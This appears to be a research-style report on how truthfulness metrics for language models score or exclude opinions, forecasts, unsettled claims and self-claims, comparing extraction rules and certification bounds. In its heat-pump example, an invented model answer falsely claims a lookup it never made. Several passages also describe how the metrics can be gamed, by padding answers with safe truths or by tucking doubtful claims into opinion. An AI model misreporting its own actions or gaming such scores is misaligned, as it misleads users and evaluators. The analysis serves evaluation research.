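# Unverifiable, Opinion and Normative Statements in Truthfulness Scores for Language Models

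## What a falsehood rate measures and which statements do not fit it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text, and some of what they write is false. Developers, buyers and regulators want to know how often. The usual answer is a fraction. An evaluator collects a sample of a model's answers and breaks each into claims, where a claim is one proposition taken from an answer so that someone can judge it separately. The falsehood rate is the share of the scored claims that are false:

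falsehood rate = false claims / scored claims

If a model's answers yield 2,000 scored claims and 30 of them are false, its falsehood rate is 1.5%. The 2,000 scored claims are the denominator.

The denominator of a falsehood rate is hard to choose because models also forecast prices, recommend purchases, weigh one good against another and report on their own conduct, and much of this is hard to call true or false. Users still see the statements that an evaluator excludes. The unscored share is the fraction of a model's statements left out of the rate. When it is large, a low falsehood rate is weak grounds for trusting the answers as a whole.

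### The claim pipeline

Most scoring of long answers follows a procedure made standard by FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a language model reads the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after for context, and writes out the claims each sentence contains, replacing pronouns such as "he" and "it" with names. Each claim becomes a Google Search query, which returns up to ten results. A second model compares the claim with those results and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" has three parts (the founding, the year and the place), and it counts as supported only if the evidence supports all of them. If the evidence contradicts any part, the whole claim counts as contradicted.

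The last step is to combine the verdicts on individual claims into a score. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses precision, P = S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of extracted claims. Precision alone would favour a model that makes one safe claim and stops, so VeriScore takes the harmonic mean of P and R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims that models produce on that kind of task. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, on a task where K is 20, has a precision of 0.8, an R of 0.4 and a score of about 0.53.

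Newer systems change the checking process more than the final labels. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, searches only when a verdict is uncertain and keeps the evidence for reuse, but it still labels each claim supported or unsupported.

One minus precision gives the share of claims that are unsupported, which is not the same as the share that are false. When human annotators working for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore merges the last two groups into "unsupported", so 45% of the claims received that label although the evidence contradicted under 3%. Some of the inconclusive claims were presumably false as well, but the annotators could not tell which from the search results. A falsehood rate therefore needs at least three labels and a rule for handling inconclusive claims.

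Even a checkable claim needs a reference time, because its truth can change. For example, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false in June. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) fixes a reference time for each claim so that its label stays the same.

The fraction is also easy to game. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, noted that dividing falsehoods by claims gives a developer a reason to pad answers with obvious truths, and they suggested combining several measures, such as falsehoods per word, per question or per conversation. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found support for this concern in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which retrained one model with five methods meant to make it more factual. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all count a supported claim even if it is irrelevant to the question. When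 the researchers removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source, K or the judging model each affected the results more than any of the five methods. Two auditors with different search tools could therefore rank the same two models differently.

### Certification and the negligent-falsehood standard

Certification is a third party's finding that a model meets a stated standard of truthfulness. Evans and colleagues place it before deployment and distinguish it from adjudication, in which a body rules on a statement that someone has reported after the system is in use. Before collecting data, a certifier has to define the estimand, the exact quantity the audit will estimate. The certifier also needs a large sample. If a model errs on one input in a thousand, the test set must include thousands of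 inputs, which in practice means automating much of the judging.

Automated judges make mistakes, and when a model rarely fails, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures it catches. Suppose a judge catches 90% of a model's real failures and wrongly flags 5% of its good answers. A model that truly fails 1% of the time will then show a failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or 5.85%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test to account for these mistakes. The certifier estimates the judge's two error rates, adjusts the threshold to allow for them, and then compares the observed failure rate with the adjusted threshold. This limits the risk of passing an unreliable model, and a separate calculation gives the risk of rejecting a good one.

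Evans and colleagues want certifiers to hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The definition refers to likelihood because nobody, including the evaluators, always knows what is false. It also considers what a system could have recognised, because a system that relied on the best information available at the time does not deserve a penalty if its statement later turns out to be false.

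Under the proposal, feasibility depends on what other AI systems of the day can do, not on how capable the particular system is. Otherwise, a company could excuse its falsehoods by deploying a system that looked weak. In one example, a system that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The statement is negligent if nearly every comparable system would have given a more accurate answer about the same hats or admitted ignorance. In another version, the evaluators and a panel of benchmark systems each give a statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and the statement fails if both scores are below a threshold.

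A rate of negligent falsehoods differs from the falsehood rate defined above. It excludes false statements that there was good reason to believe, and it can include reckless guesses that turned out to be true.

A model could also be judged by whether it believed what it said, as a person accused of lying would be. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. They would test for honesty where possible but see several problems with relying on it. Researchers have no settled way to determine what a model believes, and a developer who wanted room to deceive could build a system too opaque for anyone to try. A system made of many parts may also mislead without any single part saying what it does not believe, much as a company can mislead through a misinformed spokesperson. Finally, if training rewards a system for saying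 something false but penalizes dishonesty, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood.

Checking the statement against the world avoids these problems, but someone has to decide what is true, and the same paper warns that political interests could gain control of whoever does. It also acknowledges that the approach works less well when a model talks about itself, because without reliable tools for examining the model's internals, an evaluator has only indirect evidence.

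This was a proposal in 2021, and as of December 2026 no public scheme appears to certify that a general-purpose model's falsehood rate lies below a stated figure. The closest is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an audit of roughly four to eight weeks that covers many risks, including hallucination (fabricated output), data leaks and unsafe use of tools. This kind of certification is already sold commercially, and BSI, the British standards company, audits the operational controls. Control D002, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months and to document the results and any remedies, but it sets no maximum rate.

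The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires US federal agencies to include "truth-seeking" in new contracts for language models. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The Department of Energy (2026) has repeated the requirement in a letter on its own purchasing. Vendors show that they comply by providing documents such as a usage policy and a model card. The memo sets no error threshold and no test that every model must pass.

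Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the German edition of a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. Its contents list includes F1 scores, human rating protocols and the extraction of claims, but has no heading for truthfulness. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a public, auditable test of leading models, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The test would provide evidence but not a certificate. TruthVouch sells certificates of factual accuracy, but only for single texts. In *Content Certification*, it advertises that its scores cover factual claims, "not opinions or predictions".

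### Eight statements about a heat pump

That exclusion is hard to apply, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a user asks a model, "Should I replace my gas boiler with a heat pump?" Each of the eight statements in the invented answer below poses a different problem for the scorer.

- (a) Heat pumps move heat rather than make it.
- (b) Burning natural gas emits no carbon dioxide.
- (c) Electricity will be cheaper next winter.
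- (d) Cutting emissions matters more than saving money.
- (e) A heat pump is the best choice for you.
- (f) I checked today's subsidy rules before answering. (The model made no lookup.)
- (g) The previous owner never serviced your boiler.
- (h) In my view, heat pumps stop working below freezing.

Statements (a) and (b) are checkable claims, meaning that evidence could in practice show them to be true or false. Any physics textbook will show that (a) is true and (b) is false. Several of the others are hard to score, for four different reasons.

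A statement is truth-apt if it can be true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. Questions and commands are not truth-apt. Statement (d) is a value judgment, a statement that something is good, bad, right, wrong or ought to be done, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether value judgments can be true. An evaluator cannot settle (d) by searching for evidence. Emissions data and fuel bills are relevant, but someone who accepts every figure can still put the money first.

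No one yet knows whether (c) is true, because that depends on next winter's tariffs. Evaluators can still assess the system's confidence before then. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts the weather on a given day next year. An evaluator can estimate a probability from what is normal for the place and season and compare the system's confidence with it.

Statement (g) is about the past and is either true or false. A service record that would settle it may exist, but the evaluator does not have it. This makes (g) an unsettled claim, a truth-apt claim that the evidence available to the evaluator neither supports nor refutes. Such claims are common when a model writes about poorly documented subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the articles moved from well-known subjects to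 obscure ones, the share of claims found true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. Nearly all of the difference consisted of claims that no one could verify. These figures do not establish the paper's conclusion that the model was not asserting more falsehoods on obscure subjects, because the audit had no means of catching errors where Wikipedia's coverage ran out. Some claims also remain unsettled despite extensive evidence. Economists, for example, have studied minimum wages for decades and still disagree about the effect on employment.

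The remaining obstacle is vagueness. Even when evidence is plentiful, a vague statement does not specify what it should be compared with. "It will happen around 2pm" has no sharp boundary between true and false. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. For cases like Everest, Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each reading separately and weighting it by how likely a listener is to adopt it. If four listeners in five take "biggest" to mean tallest, the statement scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8. The annotators who checked claims for VeriScore found a simpler case, a claim about "a systematic review" in a named journal that did not specify which review.

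Several of these obstacles can apply to the same statement. "Cheaper" in (c) could mean cheaper than last winter or cheaper than gas. Statement (e) is a recommendation, and it stays vague until someone defines "best" for this household. That definition requires a value judgment about cost, comfort and carbon, and even with it, the evaluator may lack the facts about the house needed to judge the statement.

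Statements (f) and (h) do not belong in this group, despite their resemblance to the others, because both can be checked. Statement (f) is a self-claim, a statement a model makes about its own actions, abilities, reasons, confidence or inner states. Many self-claims are very hard to test, but the lookup described in (f) would have left a trace, and an evaluator with access to the system's logs can see that it did not take place, so the statement is false. Statement (h) opens like an opinion but contains an embedded factual claim, which is a checkable claim inside an opinion, recommendation, hedge or forecast. That claim is also false, because heat pumps do work below freezing, as they do in many homes in Norway and Sweden.

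An auditor who scores only the plainly factual sentences, (a) and (b), finds that one of the two is false. This gives a falsehood rate of 50%, with six of the eight statements unscored. A second auditor also scores (f) and (h) and finds three false claims in four, which raises the rate to 75% and leaves four statements unscored. Both auditors scored the same answer without misjudging any claim, but they chose different estimands. If the highest falsehood rate allowed were 60%, the model would pass with the first auditor and fail with the second.

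## How checkable statements are separated from the rest

The two auditors differed on which statements were checkable. In an automated audit, this decision is made by a prompt, a page or two of written instructions to a language model on which claims to extract and which to ignore. The prompt therefore determines which claims count in the score's denominator before anyone checks them.

### Extractors that kept nearly everything

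FActScore was designed for biographies, which consist mostly of dates, places and jobs. When a model splits their sentences into short statements, it rarely produces one that can't be checked against evidence, and FActScore had no filter for those it did produce. SAFE used FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, but applied it to 38 topics.

The approach works badly outside biographies. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on a mixture of forum posts, stories, web pages and answers to questions, and the resulting claims included "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". No search result will support the first claim, so it counts against the model as unsupported. A remark about Longwood House became four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. One error in a remark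 like that could be counted several times in the score.

SAFE does remove some claims at a later step, but only those rated irrelevant to the question. When Song and colleagues applied the full procedure to five texts, this step removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant.

### VeriScore's filter

VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event, such as the founding of a company, or a single state, such as Westborough being a town in Worcester, MA. Each claim must include the details of time and place needed to identify the event or state. VeriScore prompts the model to ignore stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. In one worked example from the prompt, a writer argues that the basketball player Kevin Garnett meant it when he said "you can't get your youth back", because NBA history might have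 been different had he played elsewhere. The only claim to extract is that Garnett said those words. In another, someone comes home to find her fiancé shouting at a house guest over wedding cake samples, and the correct output is that the sentence contains no verifiable claim.

The cake example shows that the filter removes more than opinions. The claim about the shouting is either true or false, and a neighbour might be able to confirm it, but an evaluator with a search engine cannot. VeriScore discards such claims along with statements that cannot be true or false, and its score does not show how many of each it discarded.

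To test the filter, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight sources and had three paid annotators compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for each text. The annotators chose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. Only 26 of the 360 judgments favoured SAFE, and the annotator had hesitated in 19 of those. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. This is strong evidence that VeriScore's lists are cleaner than SAFE's, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because annotators could prefer a list that still omits a good deal of verifiable content.

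The number of claims the filter finds depends heavily on the kind of text. Song and colleagues counted the verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to 200 prompts of each kind. They found 0.03 for creative stories, 0.92 for conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, 1.90 for history questions, 2.08 for biographies and 2.31 for continuations of recent non-fiction books. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so each yielded about one claim on average. If a test set held equal numbers of sentences from stories and from non-fiction, the stories would supply only about 1% of the scored claims, and the falsehood rate would describe almost only the non-fiction.

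### Claimify and the coverage requirement

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) explicitly require extracted claims to capture all the verifiable information in a text and leave out the unverifiable information. They call this requirement coverage. Their example is the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" fails because it includes an opinion and omits both numbers.

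Their own extractor, Claimify, uses a language model to decide whether a sentence has any verifiable content and, if the sentence is mixed, to rewrite it with only the verifiable part. For example, from a sentence saying that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, Claimify removes "mind blowing" and keeps the figure. From "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power of innovation" it keeps only the existence of the partnership. Because repeated runs can disagree, the model checks each sentence for verifiable content three times, and the sentence moves to the next step if at least two runs find some.

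Claimify then checks for ambiguity. If a sentence has two readings and the context would not lead a group of readers to agree on one, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. For example, it dropped a sentence that reported CNN's view of solar power and added that solar could dominate the US grid within ten years, because it was unclear whether the forecast was CNN's or the writer's. This is sensible for a fact-checker who wants to avoid misrepresenting a writer. It is a drawback in a certification audit, because a model that writes ambiguously has fewer of its statements scored.

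Claimify also treats a forecast differently when the sentence attributes it to someone else. It excludes "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation. It keeps a sentence reporting that some economists expect a regulation to double production costs, because an evaluator can check what the economists expect. The audit then tests whether the model reported the economists correctly and does not score the forecast itself.

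### The FactBench rules

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats far more statements as checkable. Its checking system, VERIFY, sorts the content of an answer into facts, claims, instructions, formatted data such as code, meta statements (remarks about the answer or the system giving it), questions and other content. It checks only the facts and claims. A claim here is an assertion that expresses a position or viewpoint, so VERIFY deliberately keeps statements that may be subjective. For example, it sends "The RTX 3060 is a powerful GPU" to the search engine along with the chip's memory bandwidth.

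Even the worked examples in the VERIFY prompt show how hard it is to separate facts from claims. One example, about a Chinese pharmaceutical company, labels "a leading chemical company" a fact but "a reputable pharmaceutical company" a claim. This inconsistency does no harm in VERIFY, which checks both types, but it would matter in any system that scored only facts.

If an opinion gets as far as the evidence search, VERIFY often rates it "undecidable", which counts as half an error in its hallucination score. This affected a comparison of two Meta models, in which Llama 3.1 405B did no better than the smaller 70B version and sometimes did worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the 30 cases with the widest gaps and found that the larger model used more words like "solid" and "well-known". For example, it called a manual for the Debian operating system "a solid foundation" for understanding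 the basics, which could not be confirmed or refuted from the evidence, while the smaller model called the same book a guidebook, which the evidence supported. A separate classifier labelled 9.4% of the larger model's statements subjective, against 7.5% of the smaller one's. The comparison was therefore unfair even though the same rule applied to both models, because the larger one made more of the subjective statements that the rule penalises.

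FactBench also filters prompts before there are any answers to score. It starts from real conversations between users and chatbots, and a language model judged which of the users' prompts called for factual answers. Only 45.8% passed. The rejected prompts included a request to play the part of the user's wife and a request for a story about a cat. An unscored share calculated from the answers to the remaining prompts would miss everything this filter removed.

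*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a stricter set of rules, in a verifiability prompt that it credits to FactBench. Under this prompt, a claim is verifiable if it is specific, objective and about the past or present. Evaluative words such as "suitable" disqualify a claim unless it gives them a measurable meaning. Claims about the future are also unverifiable unless they state their own condition in the form "if X, then Y". The prompt's example is that if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, the price of gold could drop.

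The reason given for the exception is that an evaluator can assess such a claim for logical consistency and plausibility, which is a weaker standard than truth. Nobody can observe a world without gold jewellery, and "could drop" is compatible with almost any outcome there. Such claims are nearly impossible to get wrong, so counting them makes it easier to pad the denominator with safe statements.

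Liu and Wang use the prompt in training as well as in scoring. Their method penalizes a model when too small a share of its claims passes the filter as verifiable. This trains the model to write claims that pass, which may be good for readers, but the filter then no longer measures how the model would write without such training.

### Where the written rules conflict

The prompt in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) directly conflicts with the one in Liu and Wang's paper. It rejects all hypothetical scenarios and counterfactuals, along with future events, vague statements, personal experiences and judgments about what should be. For example, the statement that "Parasite" won the Academy Award for Best Picture is verifiable, but the statement that it deserved to win is not. The table compares five sets of rules. "No rule" means that the instructions do not directly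 address that kind of statement, so the language model decides.

| Kind of statement | VeriScore | Claimify | VERIFY's types | Prompt in Liu and Wang | Trinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | No rule | Out, unless credited to someone | No rule | Out | Out |
| "If X, then Y" | Out | No rule | No rule | In | Out |
| Opinion or viewpoint | Out | Out, but any factual part stays | In | Out, unless measurable | Out |
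| Advice | Out | Out | Out | No rule | No rule |
| Remark about the model itself | No rule | Out, if about missing information | Out | No rule | No rule |

The last two prompts both exclude statement (c) from the heat-pump answer, "Electricity will be cheaper next winter". If the model had written "If gas prices fall, electricity will be cheaper next winter", the prompt in Liu and Wang's paper would accept it, but Trinh and colleagues' ban on hypotheticals would probably still exclude it. The added condition makes the forecast more precise, but it doesn't make next winter's tariffs any easier to look up.

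The rules also differ on how much surrounding text to consider. Claimify's prompt requires the model to read the neighbouring sentences, so the single word "John" counts as verifiable when it answers the question of who runs a company. The prompt in Liu and Wang's paper has the model judge the claim alone, and a claim fails if it contains an unexplained reference such as "the war". The same sentence can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the system fills in names before or after it applies the filter.

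These conflicts arise partly because "verifiable" covers several separate obstacles, seen in the heat-pump answer, and each prompt combines them differently. "My grandpa assembled a TV" fails VeriScore's test because it describes a personal experience, even though it is clearly either true or false.

### The heat-pump answer under two rule sets

VeriScore and VERIFY differ most, so they make the clearest comparison. The next table shows the results of applying each system's written instructions to the eight statements by hand. A language model following the same instructions might classify some statements differently.

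| Statement | VeriScore | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Heat pumps move heat | Scored: true | Scored: true |
| (b) Burning gas emits no carbon dioxide | Scored: false | Scored: false |
| (c) Electricity will be cheaper | Dropped: no evidence yet | Scored: undecidable |
| (d) Emissions matter more than money | Dropped: opinion | Scored: undecidable |
| (e) A heat pump is best for you | Dropped: advice | Scored: undecidable |
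| (f) I checked today's rules | Dropped: personal experience | Dropped: meta statement |
| (g) The boiler was never serviced | Dropped: private matter | Scored: undecidable |
| (h) In my view, they fail below freezing | Unclear | Scored: false |

VERIFY scores seven statements and finds two false, a falsehood rate of 29%. VeriScore's result depends on how the model handles (h). If the model treats (h) as an opinion because of the words "in my view" and drops it, two statements remain and one is false, a rate of 50%. If the model ignores those words and scores the engineering claim, two of three statements are false, a rate of 67%. Under the 60% limit supposed earlier, the answer passes with VERIFY, but with VeriScore it passes only if the model drops (h).

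Neither system scores (f), the invented lookup, because both sets of rules are written for evidence from a web search rather than from the provider's logs.

### How well people and models draw the line

Written rules matter more because people don't always agree on which statements can be checked. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators, one of them an author of the paper, mark which of the 6,490 sentences in 396 Microsoft Copilot answers contained a verifiable factual claim. The annotators had written guidelines with examples and did two practice rounds in which they discussed their disagreements.

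The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. It reached 0.86 for the labels annotators felt confident about. Researchers commonly require an alpha of at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

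About 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim. Two annotators who labelled sentences at random in that proportion would disagree on 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 of them, or 47%. An alpha of 0.72 therefore implies that, even after training with the same guidelines, two careful annotators would disagree on 0.28 × 47%, or about 13%, which is roughly one sentence in eight. The alpha from the first practice round implies disagreement on closer to one in four, which is a better guide to what happens when people apply such rules without having settled the hard cases together.

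Metropolitansky and Larson then compared six automatic methods with the human labels, running them all on GPT-4o. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT only classify sentences, while the other four extract claims. One of those four, DnD, has no instructions for sentences without a factual claim.

| Method | Factual sentences found | Other sentences correctly left out | Accuracy | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
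| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 12,533 |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% | 81.6% | – |
| Factcheck-GPT | 96.1% | 56.5% | 81.5% | – |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 7,475 |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 65.0% | 24,185 |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 63.7% | 29,036 |

Calling every sentence factual would have been right about 63% of the time, so SAFE and DnD add almost nothing as filters. VeriScore has the opposite weakness. It accepts very few sentences that lack a factual claim, but it misses about a third of those in which the annotators found one. Its earlier comparison with SAFE could not have revealed this.

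The table somewhat overstates Claimify's lead, because some of the errors it lists for VeriScore are differences of definition. Claimify's prompt shares many examples with the annotators' guidelines, including the partnership between Company X and Company Y. The human labels therefore follow the definition Claimify was given, while VeriScore was given a different one.

The last column matters most for a falsehood rate. DnD extracted nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers, partly because it accepted more sentences and partly because it split each one into more claims. If every method extracted the same 150 false claims, the falsehood rate would be 2.0% with VeriScore, 1.2% with Claimify and 0.5% with DnD.

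Judging statements without their context excludes a much larger share of them. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and asked a language model, which saw only the statements, to sort them into verifiable, ambiguous and unverifiable. They discarded all those not classed as verifiable, about 42% of the examples. The benchmarks' creators had considered all of these statements fit for checking. Many of the rejected statements probably lacked only context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which needs just the previous sentence to explain what "this" is.

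The filter still left ambiguous and mislabeled examples. Among the 1,749 examples that remained after further pruning and balancing, Seo and colleagues found at least 159 (9.1%) where it was debatable whether the source document supported the statement. They also found 117 with wrong labels. After they removed the ambiguous examples and corrected the labels, a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among the nine models they ranked.

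### Whether the boundary can carry a pass-or-fail decision

These classifiers ran on models from around 2024. The best models of late 2026 would surely follow a given prompt more faithfully, but they could not resolve a conflict between two prompts. And when trained readers are split on a sentence, there is no correct answer for a model to find.

How much the remaining error matters depends on what the filter misses. If each sentence counts as one claim, and the few wrongly admitted sentences are left aside, then:

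rate over all factual sentences = found × rate among those found + missed × rate among those missed

VeriScore finds 67.8% of factual sentences, so a model with a measured falsehood rate of 1% would have a true rate of 2% if 4.1% of the missed sentences were false. Claimify finds 93.9%, so about 17% of the missed sentences would have to be false for the true rate to reach 2%. No one has published the error rate among missed sentences for either system. There is some reason to expect it to be higher than average, because factual claims are easiest to miss when they appear inside advice or opinion, and training a model to score well would reward it for putting doubtful claims there.

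The distinction is therefore reliable enough for a pass-or-fail decision only under fairly strict conditions. The certifier has to fix the prompt, the extracting model and the treatment of context in advance, as part of the estimand, and publish them with the result. It also has to estimate how many factual sentences the filter misses and check a sample of those by hand. A pass is meaningful if the model passes however the disputed statements are counted. If the verdict depends on how they are counted, the audit is inconclusive. Certificates issued under different extraction rules are not comparable, even when they report the same percentage.

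## Excluding statements or classifying them: what each choice does to the score

Sorting a model's statements gives an evaluator four counts: true claims (T), false claims (F), unsettled claims (U) and statements that are not truth-apt, such as value judgments (E). An evaluator who excludes statements removes those in E, and often those in U, then publishes the rate for the rest. One who classifies them publishes all four counts alongside any rate.

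The heat-pump answer gives T = 1 (statement a), F = 3 (b, f and h), U = 2 (c and g) and E = 2 (d and e). The falsehood rate is 3/8, or 38%, if all eight statements stay in the denominator. Excluding E raises it to 3/6, or 50%, and excluding both E and U raises it to 3/4, or 75%. If the evaluator excludes E but counts the unsettled claims (U) as false, the rate is 5/6, or 83%.

### The formulas on real answers

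Most benchmarks discard the statements needed for this comparison, but JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese dataset presented in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, labels them. The dataset uses 85 questions drawn at random from a collection about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. For each question, two models picked at random from a pool of eleven, dating from about 2023 and 2024, each generated an answer. A small language model then split the 170 answers into claims.

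Three professional annotators compared each claim with up to ten web pages from a fixed list of sources, including government sites, newspapers and listed companies. They labelled each claim supported, refuted, lacking enough information or "Unevaluable". The last label covers value judgments, comparisons with no stated standard (such as a "large" budget), hypothetical conditionals and the model's remarks about its own position or limits. Of the 1,913 claims, 929 were labelled supported (T), 250 refuted (F), 559 lacking enough information (U) and 175 unevaluable (E).

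| Convention | Formula | Rate | Unscored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, count only F as false | F / (T + F + U + E) | 13.1% | 0% |
| Drop E | F / (T + F + U) | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Drop E and U | F / (T + F) | 21.2% | 38.4% |
| Drop E, count U as half false | (F + U/2) / (T + F + U) | 30.5% | 9.1% |
| Drop E, count U as false | (F + U) / (T + F + U) | 46.5% | 9.1% |
| Count U and E as false | (F + U + E) / (T + F + U + E) | 51.4% | 0% |

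The same labels on the same answers give rates from 13% to 51%. Existing systems use several of these rows. VeriScore's "unsupported" share corresponds to the fifth row, or to the sixth for any opinion its filter misses, and VERIFY gives undecidable claims half weight, as in the fourth. The benchmark's paper reports 13.1% in its table of labels, but its text reports that about one in five verifiable claims is incorrect, which is the third row.

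These figures don't measure how often chatbots say false things in ordinary use, because the questions concern subjects on which misinformation was already circulating and the models are old.

The voting rules also affected the counts. A claim counted as Unevaluable only if all three annotators said so, which kept E small. If two called it an opinion and the third chose "not enough information", it went into U. Another rule kept U small by letting one annotator who found supporting or contradicting evidence outweigh two who found none. If 50 of the claims in U had gone into E instead, the rate in the second row would have risen from 14.4% to 14.8%, and the rate in the fifth row would have fallen from 46.5% to 45.0%. The third row would not have changed, because it uses neither count.

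E also includes statements that can be true or false. For example, a model's remark that it cannot provide details about an incident is a claim about itself, and may well be false. In the last step of extraction, the language model revised each claim to make it concrete and objectively verifiable, which probably removed some opinions and advice before the annotators saw the claims. The original answers may therefore have contained more than 9.1% of such material.

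The annotators also recorded whether each claim answered the question directly, added related information or was irrelevant. Dropping U and E removes 66% of the irrelevant claims, which matters little, but it also removes 34% of the claims that directly answer the question, and users are most likely to act on those.

### What dropping unsettled claims assumes

Let q be the unknown share of unsettled claims that are false. The falsehood rate over all truth-apt claims is then:

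rate = (F + qU) / (T + F + U)

Suppose T claims are true, F are false and U are unsettled, and that a share q of the unsettled claims is in fact false. The false share of all claims is then (F + qU) / (T + F + U). Dropping U gives F / (T + F), which matches that share only if q = F / (T + F), meaning that unsettled claims are false exactly as often as settled ones. In JSFactCheckBench, about 119 of the 559 unsettled claims would have to be false. The other conventions also assume a value for q. Keeping U in the denominator without counting any of it as false sets q at 0, giving it half weight sets q at 0.5, and counting all of it as false sets q at 1.

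There is no general reason to expect any of these values. An evaluator can find nothing to cite for an invented detail or for a true but obscure one. Only 2 of the 1,913 claims had no candidate page, so when annotators could not decide whether a claim was true, it was usually because the pages they had did not settle it.

The benchmark's builders had annotators mark a claim as supported if it said that something had not happened and none of the pages mentioned the event. This is reasonable for a claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced something, because its announcements are public. It is riskier for events that nobody would have reported. The rule moves claims from U to T only because the pages don't mention the event.

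### Bounds that need no assumption about unsettled claims

Whatever q is, it lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula gives the lowest and highest rates compatible with the labels:

F / (T + F + U) ≤ rate ≤ (F + U) / (T + F + U)

For JSFactCheckBench, the bounds are 14.4% and 46.5%. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from around 1990 for data with missing outcomes, such as surveys that some people do not answer. The distance between the bounds is U / (T + F + U), here 32 percentage points. Collecting more claims of the same kind does not reduce this distance; only determining whether more of them are true or false does. The bounds also have sampling error, which is larger than it would be for 1,913 independent claims because the claims come from only 85 questions.

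If the extractor passes only claims that can be true or false, the upper bound on the share of false claims is one minus precision, so a reported precision score already gives that bound. For the 320 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked for VeriScore, the upper bound is 45% and the lower bound is 2.8%.

A certifier could pass a model if the upper bound is below the permitted rate, fail it if the lower bound is above that rate, and otherwise return no verdict. In the heat-pump example, the bounds are 50% and 83%, so a certifier with a permitted rate of 60% would return no verdict. The auditor who excluded U and E calculated a rate of 75% and failed the model.

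Under this rule, an evaluator can certify a falsehood rate below 1% only by leaving fewer than 1% of the truth-apt claims unsettled. Even on well-known subjects, the LLMPEDIA audit found only 94% of claims true, so the upper bound on the falsehood rate is 6%.

A certifier who finds the bounds too wide can either settle more claims or defend a narrower range for q. Suppose there are grounds to think that unsettled claims are between one and two times as likely to be false as settled ones. In JSFactCheckBench, q would then lie between 21.2% and 42.4%, and the rate between 21.2% and 28.0%. Because the assumption is stated, critics who reject it can recompute the result. A certificate that reports 21.2% without mentioning U makes a stronger, unstated assumption that unsettled claims are false exactly as often as settled ones.

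### Answers with no scored claims

Whole answers can also drop out of a score. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH) on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and scored the long answers with VeriScore. None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. The only two significant gains appeared after irrelevant claims were removed. One was very small, and the other came from FAITH, which had made the answers extremely short.

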